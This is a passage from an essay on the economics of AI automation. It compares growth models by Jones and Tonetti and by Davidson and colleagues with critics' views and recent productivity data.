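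Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about a recent article by Charles Jones, cites a gain of 19% from replacing all cognitive labour, which the article treats as half of the economy's inputs. This matches the table's figure for a σ of 0.2. The post adds that GDP may miss the most valuable results of research, such as decades of extra healthy life, which could matter more than the effect on growth.

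These gains would be larger if displaced workers took other jobs. The formula holds the output of all other tasks constant, as if displaced workers stopped working. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ). Automating a third of the economy at a σ of 0.3 would then raise GDP by 78% instead of 19%. Office workers won't all become good electricians or nurses, so the actual gain would probably fall between these figures, and it should move towards the higher one as people retrain.

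### Two simulations of the next fifty years

A one-time gain can also start a feedback loop. Higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate this loop at two speeds:

| | If history continues | If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
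| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite shortly before 2060 |

Infinite income only means that the equations no longer describe a real economy. Ord is not sure that anyone who works on such models expects income to become infinite. Charles Jones presented a somewhat faster version of the second simulation in slides for a May 2026 talk, with growth of 13% in 2040.

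The second simulation begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the American average, so the date of 2060 assumes a jump in growth that has not happened. Growth also explodes only if machines can eventually do nearly every task. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth in both simulations ends up at the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. In the slower simulation, the two outcomes are indistinguishable for about 75 years.

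The strength of the feedback loop determines whether growth can explode. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

(people's yearly improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / economic growth

where the automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The past rate of 1.7% gives (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7) / 3%, or almost exactly 1. The computer industry's 4% gives about 2. Above 1, growth explodes, and below 1 it settles at a steady rate. In the slower simulation the exact value is 0.95, and the steady rate is 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to approach it.

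So even the cautious simulation describes an economy close to the dividing line. If machines took over 2% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7%, the loop's strength would be 1.1. The ChatGPT data aren't precise enough to distinguish between these two rates.

Judging by past technologies, AI's effect on economic growth will probably be slow at first. Average American income has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the internet. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) thinks it distinctly possible that AI will raise this rate, but he expects large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

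### When feedback outruns the bottlenecks

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one research sector speeds up progress in others. Better software, for example, helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more agents. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

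In the idea production function introduced at the start, a field's growth rate is proportional to S^λ · A^(−β). If A is the efficiency of AI software and agents do all the research on it, the number of researchers, S, is proportional to the number of chips times A, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of agents. With a fixed number of chips, the growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is greater than β (λ/β > 1).

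With several fields that all benefit from better AI, the ratios add up. Suppose that agents account for a fraction f of the research effort in each field, and that σ within research is 1. In this simplified version, growth explodes if

f₁ · λ₁/β₁ + f₂ · λ₂/β₂ + … > 1

For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the return to research puts λ/β at about 1. For chips, the β of 0.2 derived from Moore's law gives a ratio of about 5. If agents do all the software research and 5% of the chip research, the sum is 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.25, so a small amount of automation outside software is enough to push it clearly past the threshold. Davidson and colleagues get a similar result in their simulation, where full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

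Bottlenecks enter through f. When σ is below 1, the effect of automation depends on the automated tasks' share of research costs. Baumol's effect reduces that share as machines get better, just as the time spent on shirts fell from 50% of the working day to 11%. The sum stays above 1 only if agents take over new tasks quickly enough to offset this decline. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

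*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives one reason why automation might outweigh Baumol's effect. In its model, machines learn from data they collect while working. When tasks are complements, firms put more of their machines into the tasks with the least data, because those tasks limit overall output. The machines then gather the missing data, and the spread of automation outweighs Baumol's effect.

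The starting conditions for Davidson and colleagues' simulation do not yet exist. In August, AI did 26% of Anthropic's research largely unsupervised. If f is 0.26 for software and 0.05 for chips, the sum above is about 0.5. The sum could rise quickly, but the last parts of the work may well be the hardest to automate, and software research also needs compute for experiments. Even if AI did improve rapidly, factories, hospitals and building sites would have to put it to use before the gains appeared in national output.

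### How soon the last human tasks could go

The blog Bayesian Investor made a different criticism of Jones and Tonetti's calibration in July 2026. It argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, so the debate should be about how soon robots can do general work. The blogger expects robots to reach that point around the end of this decade and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Scarce energy would still limit such an economy, but a lack of workers mostly would not.

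The two sides differ greatly about the speed of automation. By ChatGPT's figures, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines kept taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, as in the past, that share would take about 170 years to fall to 1%. At the computer industry's rate of roughly 4%, it would take a little over 70 years. To reach 1% in ten years, machines would have to take over about a quarter of the remaining tasks every year.

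Bayesian Investor is right that Jones and Tonetti's data can't rule this out. The series end between 2017 and 2023 and cover machines each built for one purpose. A system that can learn many tasks could break the pattern, and data on earlier machines wouldn't predict it. The positive evidence is weaker, consisting largely of METR's time horizons and similar benchmarks, and the claim that the same trend applies to physical work. But METR tests only tasks done on a computer, and the humanoid robots at BMW's plant did a single repetitive job. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will keep for several decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

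### Ordinary work or research

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object to the emphasis on research. They argue that most of the economic gains from AI would come from automating ordinary work. Research accounts for only about 3% of the economy, whereas wages make up about two-thirds of national income. Erdil and Besiroglu have a commercial interest in this view, as co-founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs.

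As a rough comparison, suppose agents took over a tenth of all work at negligible cost, and the people who had done it found equally productive jobs. This would save 6.7% of the economy's costs and raise output by about 7%. If agents instead made all research 1.5 times as fast, raising TFP growth from 1.2% to 1.8% a year, the economy would need more than eleven years to gain as much.

Automating ordinary work also lets the workforce grow with the number of machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review models of this in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find that fully automating production would change growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Binder's input-output calculations, in which output doubles in about a year using existing technology, depend on the same mechanism.

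In the comparison above, faster research would catch up and be ahead after twelve years. It could stay ahead for decades, although its lead would gradually shrink as ideas get harder to find. The machines that took over so many tasks after 1950 came from research. Research also has an early advantage because agents can already do some of it on a computer, while much ordinary work can't be automated until capable robots exist.

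### What the economic data show so far

AI has so far affected the American economy mainly through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. He found that the construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment goes on imports. When the accompanying rise in share prices is included, the boom raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

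This extra demand could disappear if share prices fell, and it would exist even if the data centres never made anyone more productive. Furman's simulation leaves out any effect of AI on productivity. He thinks a small effect is beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Economists at the Federal Reserve are similarly cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had little effect on national productivity. They think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and note that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all. They did most of the analysis in June, so it misses the second half of a year of rapid change. But the economist Alex Imas changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the official figures. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*,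 he now interprets them as showing the first gains from AI.

Part of the disagreement comes from how statisticians measure productivity during an investment boom. Firms that adopt a new technology spend a lot on software, training and reorganisation. Official statistics miss some of what this work creates, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, when the investment raises output. This may have hidden up to 1.6 percentage points of American TFP growth a year, according to research described in the economics journal International Productivity Monitor (2026), which is more than the average growth rate since 1950.

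Such errors are also larger than the effects some economists expect. Daron Acemoglu has estimated that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year.

The three competing models make almost the same prediction for 2026, so ordinary growth today is compatible with all of them. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth rises by an average of only 0.01 percentage points a year until 2075. In Davidson and colleagues' model, the explosion begins after agents have taken over software research. In Bayesian Investor's, it begins after robots can do general work.

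Small changes would also take a long time to detect. Suppose that yearly productivity growth typically varies by 1.5 percentage points for unrelated reasons. Economists would then need about 36 years of data to clearly detect a permanent rise of half a point, but could detect a rise of three points within a year or two. They could therefore see an explosion in national statistics soon after it started, but would not get much warning beforehand.

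The division of income might be more informative. If AI mostly improves tasks that machines already do, the share of income going to computing should eventually fall as its price drops. If machines are quickly taking over human tasks, capital's share should rise and labour's should fall. Even then, economists would have to wait for the investment boom to pass. The share going to information technology also rose during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, before its long decline.
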